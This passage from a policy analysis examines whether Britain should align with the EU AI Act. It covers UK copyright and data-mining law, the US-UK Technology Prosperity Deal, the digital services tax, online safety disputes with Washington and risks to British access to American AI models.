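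Menon, in *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition*, bases the argument on one dispute, over text and data mining. This uses software to copy and analyse large amounts of material in search of patterns, as AI developers do when they train a model. Under the EU's opt-out rule, a developer in Paris can copy a news site that has not reserved its rights. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research, so a developer in London needs the publisher's permission.

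British copyright law is stricter than EU law on this subject, so alignment would loosen it. Technology companies, which tend to dislike the AI Act, would therefore gain from the EU's copyright rule, while many musicians, writers and publishers oppose it.

British governments have tried twice to change the law. In 2022 the Conservatives proposed to allow mining for any purpose, with no opt-out, and abandoned the idea after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024 Labour began a consultation on four options:

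- leaving the law alone
- requiring a licence in every case
- creating a broad exception for data mining
- creating an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's

Labour preferred the opt-out, but most respondents rejected it, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Kendall then said that the government "no longer has a preferred option", as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. Ministers will not reform the law immediately and plan to gather more evidence and watch what other countries do, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026).

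Even that work has fallen behind schedule. The government had planned a consultation on digital replicas for the summer, but on 13 October the chair of the culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, wrote to ask when it would start (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked what had happened to a promised taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, which had been unclear since the government abolished the technology department in July.

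Britain has made little progress on transparency about AI training data. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government answered in August that it would look at best practice as part of a review. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring summaries of training data, though these need not list every work.

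Menon is right about the delay and that it favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and private licensing deals. His case for the EU's rule is weaker. He cites an estimate of up to £510 billion a year in growth by 2035 from Public First, a consultancy that researched data mining for Microsoft and of which he is also a director. This is about a sixth of the present British economy, so it is presumably an estimate of what AI as a whole might add. A change to copyright law could account for only part of it.

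Biga (2026), in the Meta-funded *The Battle for Data*, also favours the opt-out. He accepts that any rule that makes training data easier to get leaves its owners with less, and that the opt-out works only if owners can signal it in a standard, machine-readable form. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* was more cautious than either. It described the economic effect of Britain's current mining rules as uncertain, but said they might be limiting growth.

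Many creators would dispute that Britain is drifting. In their view, the law clearly requires companies to get permission before copying their work for profit, but nobody enforces it. Equity's petition, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, calls enforcement of copyright and data protection law "completely lacking". These creators would see keeping the present law as a policy in itself, and would say that adopting the EU's opt-out rewards companies that ignored that law.

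The EU's rule may also change. In January the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called for full transparency about training material and fair payment for its owners, and Lewis Silkin concluded that the EU's position was too unsettled for Britain to align with.

The courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty Images' case against Stability AI in November, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that Stability infringed its copyright by offering in Britain an image model trained abroad on Getty's photographs. The High Court disagreed in 2025 because the model does not store copies of the photographs. A win for Getty would make it riskier to offer models trained abroad to British customers, but it would not decide whether a company may train a commercial model in Britain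 without a licence, because Getty had dropped that part of its case.

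## How does the United States affect the decision?

Britain relies on American companies for most of the leading AI models it uses and for much of the money behind its data centres. The United States also bought about £60 billion of British goods in 2024, roughly a sixth of Britain's goods exports. Any British minister who wanted to adopt the EU AI Act would therefore have to consider Washington's reaction. So far, American officials have complained to Britain mainly about its tax on digital services and its online safety law.

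The decision could also affect defence. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham told the UN in September that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States. In the same speech he called for global AI rules, which Donald Trump rejects. The two governments can evidently disagree about regulating AI and still work together on its military uses.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

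Britain worked hard to get a technology agreement with Trump. In July 2025, Peter Mandelson, then ambassador in Washington, told Keir Starmer in a briefing letter that it was "vital" to make progress on the agreement during Trump's coming visit to Scotland. He suggested that Starmer mention the passage of Trump's tax and spending bill as a "landmark advance". Less than two weeks before the letter, Mandelson had praised Britain's freedom from EU regulation. The government released the letter in November 2026 (Cole, 2026, *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show*).

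Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025. It covers AI, nuclear power and quantum technology. The text of the deal is the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. In it, the two governments say they intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", carry out joint research and promote exports of their chips, data centres and models.

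The Technology Prosperity Deal's most specific passage on AI policy covers Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two bodies are to work towards best practice in measuring AI models and setting standards for them, study what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes this as strengthening and refocusing their existing partnership. The deal does not guarantee the British institute access to any model.

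Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape how British law and regulation develop. The trade association BritishAmerican Business, in *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, counted 27 commitments in the memorandum. None is legally binding or requires either government to spend money, so any influence on British law would be political. Either side can leave, with 180 days' notice if they can't agree on a date.

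Adopting the AI Act would not breach the memorandum, which never mentions the EU. Washington might complain that the Act is not "pro-innovation", but the two governments did not define the phrase.

The British and American institutes' work on standards could matter more in the long run. If they agreed on one way to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and the EU later required another, Britain would find it harder to adopt the European test after building its own work around the one it shares with the United States. It could try to bring the two tests together, since the British Standards Institution still helps to write European standards.

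### Stalled talks and missing investment

The memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement that Britain and the United States announced in May 2025. This gave Washington a reason to hold up AI cooperation over a dispute about something else, such as food.

The UK-US technology deal stalled within three months over Britain's online safety rules, digital taxes and restrictions on American farm products, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted. In late October, Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with no agreement on the digital tax or online safety.

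American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly in data centres and other AI infrastructure. The memorandum does not oblige the companies to carry out their plans, and they have since dropped some of them. *The Guardian* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had pulled out.

Britain had neither adopted the AI Act nor passed an AI law of its own when OpenAI withdrew. Staying outside the Act may please investors, but it doesn't guarantee that they will invest. Data centres also need cheap electricity, land and local consent, and Kirkwood reports that the public largely opposes the building programme the deal depends on.

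### The digital services tax

The American demand with the clearest financial cost to Britain concerns tax. Since 2020 Britain has charged 2% on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company pays only if these services bring in more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from users in Britain. Almost all the companies affected are American, which is why the White House calls the tax discriminatory.

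The tax raised £944 million in the 2025–26 financial year, Chandler reported. That is useful money for the Treasury, but small compared with the exports a tariff could hit, and Trump has made three rounds of threats in 2026:

- **April:** Trump threatened a "big tariff" if Britain kept the tax. The Treasury answered that it was "fair" and "proportionate", in Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026).
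- **June:** He threatened a 100% tariff, though reports differ on whom he meant. Ingham (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*, took the threat to cover any country with such a tax. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* limited it to EU countries planning new ones.
- **August:** Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, insisted that the threats were "not a bluff", according to The Spectator's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026).

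By 19 August the British government had become willing to reconsider the tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Kirkwood cites a more limited account from Politico, in which Britain would give up the tax only once a global solution could replace it. This would be a smaller concession than it sounds, because Britain always presented the tax as temporary until countries agreed on how to tax these companies.

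Chandler reported that in April an unnamed source in the technology department feared that aligning with the EU would stop Britain from making exceptions to its digital services tax for American companies. This fear looks misplaced, because the EU has no common digital services tax. France, Italy and Spain each levy their own, and Britain could abolish its tax even if it adopted the whole AI Act.

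### Online safety rules

The Online Safety Act is harder to trade away, because it protects children and the public expects the government to enforce it. On 14 September 2026, American diplomats called British officials to a private meeting at the US embassy in London. PoliticsHome's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026) reported that the diplomats criticised the Act, a planned ban on social media for under-16s, and plans to make public broadcasters more prominent online.

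The dispute already affects some AI products. Ofcom was enforcing British online safety law against an American company when it investigated X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Washington could therefore object to British rules on AI even if Britain never aligned with the EU AI Act.

### Has Washington objected to the AI Act?

American officials have criticised Europe's approach to AI. JD Vance, the vice-president, warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Two months later the American mission in Brussels urged the European Commission not to adopt the existing draft of its code of practice for general-purpose models.

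The United States does not appear to have publicly demanded that Britain, in particular, stay out of the Act. Trump came close to a general demand in August 2025, when he threatened tariffs and export controls against countries whose digital rules harmed American companies. Coates (2026), in *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax*, quotes his list of offending rules: digital taxes, digital services laws and digital markets regulations. AI law was not on the list, but Trump could easily add it. American officials may have raised the Act in private.

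The source in the technology department went further, telling Chandler that the United States had "thrown" investment at Britain in return for the "same freedom" from regulation. American companies that saw their investment as part of such a bargain might regard alignment as breaking it. But the source was an anonymous official who opposed alignment and so had a strong incentive to describe the investment this way, and the Tech Prosperity Deal contains no such bargain.

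Sweden is better evidence because it belongs to the EU and must apply the AI Act. In May 2026 it signed its own technology deal with Washington. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America* (2026), the two governments plan to cooperate on AI within Sweden's legal obligations, including "current and future" EU laws. The Trump administration was therefore willing to make a technology deal with a country bound by the Act and any later changes to it.

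Unlike Britain's deal, the Swedish one contains no promise to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and no partnership between AI testing institutes. Sweden was also bound by the Act before it negotiated, so Washington had nothing to gain by objecting. Washington might react more sharply if Britain moved from voluntary testing to European rules it was free to refuse.

Enforcing the AI Act's rules would probably cause Britain more trouble with the United States than adopting them. On 24 July 2026 Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices over billions of dollars in fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. If Britain copied the Act's penalties, it could fine a model developer with a worldwide turnover of £100 billion up to £3 billion, more than three times what the digital services tax raises in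 a year. Most of the developers at risk would be American.

### Reassurances before Burnham took office

Before becoming prime minister in July, Burnham suggested he would support stronger enforcement of technology rules and drop what he saw as Starmer's boosterism about the industry, Kirkwood reports. British diplomats evidently thought this might alarm Washington. Days before he took office, they tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

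The reassurances are good evidence that British officials worried about the American reaction to a change of prime minister, but weak evidence about the AI Act. A promise not to "target" American companies could concern taxes, competition cases or online safety fines, and a government could argue that a law applying equally to developers in London and San Francisco targets neither. The government refused to accommodate the Act four months after the reassurances, and by then ministers had several domestic reasons to refuse.

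The closest known link between Washington and a British decision on AI law dates from February 2025, when ministers postponed Labour's own AI bill, reportedly with the Trump administration in mind. That bill had little to do with the EU.

### Would regulation cost Britain access to American models?

Jonathan Reynolds has warned that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. His warning is worth taking seriously because companies have delayed releasing AI products in Europe before, but how well those delays support it depends on which laws caused them.

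Google opened its chatbot Bard in Britain and the United States in March 2023, but did not launch it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information. Meta's AI assistant reached Americans in September 2023, British users in October 2024 and the EU in March 2025. Meta blamed the EU delay on Europe's complex regulation, and its main dispute with regulators was over training AI on people's posts. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not allow companies based in the EU to use them directly, although they could use products other companies had built on them.

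Being outside the EU can benefit British users, who got Bard and Meta's assistant months before people in the EU, but it doesn't always help. In April 2025 OpenAI left out both Britain and the EU when it first gave ChatGPT a better memory of users' past conversations, saying that some places required extra reviews. Most of these delays arose from data protection, as did Meta's earlier decision to withhold a model from the EU, and much of Britain's data protection law still resembles the EU's.

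None of these companies gave the AI Act as its main reason. The nearest thing to a threat over the Act came in May 2023, while it was still a draft. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in London that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the code of practice.

All these cases predate August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to fine model developers. A company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover might decide differently, so it is too early to conclude that the Act will never lead a developer to withhold a model from Europeans.

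Even so, Reynolds's argument is stronger against a separate British law than against alignment. Developers that sell in France must already follow the AI Act, but a British law with different tests would give them extra work for a much smaller market, and some might release their products later in Britain. Alignment has a drawback too, since Britain has sometimes received products before the EU and would probably lose that head start.

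The AI Security Institute could lose its early access to models more easily than the public could lose access to finished products. Constantin reported that officials fear losing this early access if a new regulator is created. That fear is plausible, but Anthropic's refusal to give access in September shows that having no regulator doesn't guarantee it.

### When Washington cut off access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The models returned on 1 July.

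Britain had passed no AI law that could have provoked this, and the light regulation that ministers present as an advantage did not protect it. EU membership would not have helped either, because American export controls do not depend on whether a customer's country has adopted the AI Act.

The episode weakens Reynolds's case by showing that Britain can lose access to AI models without regulating anything. It also supports a better argument than the one he used, because it proves that Washington has the means to punish a country whose laws it dislikes. There is no public evidence that Washington has threatened to cut Britain off over regulation, but a cautious minister might not want to take that risk.

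Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) concluded instead that Britain cannot rely on allies and should fund its start-ups better and build more of the technology itself. This would reduce the risk, though training competitive models would take years and a great deal of computing power. The government has been slow even to plan for a shorter interruption. Koopman (2026), in *Labour warned UK at risk of foreign tech giants 'pulling the plug'*, reported a warning in September that the government had "no plan" for losing foreign systems on which critical services depend.

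### Regulatory freedom in return for investment

Critics think Britain is giving up too much for promises that may come to nothing. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* argues that politicians like memorandums because they can announce something important without committing to deliver it, and accuses the government of selling out British talent to large technology companies. Kirkwood asks whether ministers will trade away their powers over digital companies and what Britain would gain. In a letter to Burnham on 21 September, Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaign groups urged him to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies.

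The critics are right that the investment is uncertain, as OpenAI's withdrawal showed. Their case is weaker if they mean that Britain has already given up its rules. By late October the government had kept both the digital services tax and the Online Safety Act through more than a year of American pressure, though this left the technology deal unfinished. In April the Treasury responded publicly that the tax was fair and that Britain would keep negotiating a wider economic deal. Ministers can also argue that £31 billion of planned investment was worth pursuing even if some of it never arrived.

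Britain gives up relatively little by doing what Washington wants on the AI Act, because ministers had their own reasons for refusing to align and the refusal doesn't reduce tax revenue or remove existing protections. But Britain can expect little in return, because American negotiators have no reason to offer concessions for a refusal it has already announced, and the disputes holding up the technology deal are about food, tax and online safety.
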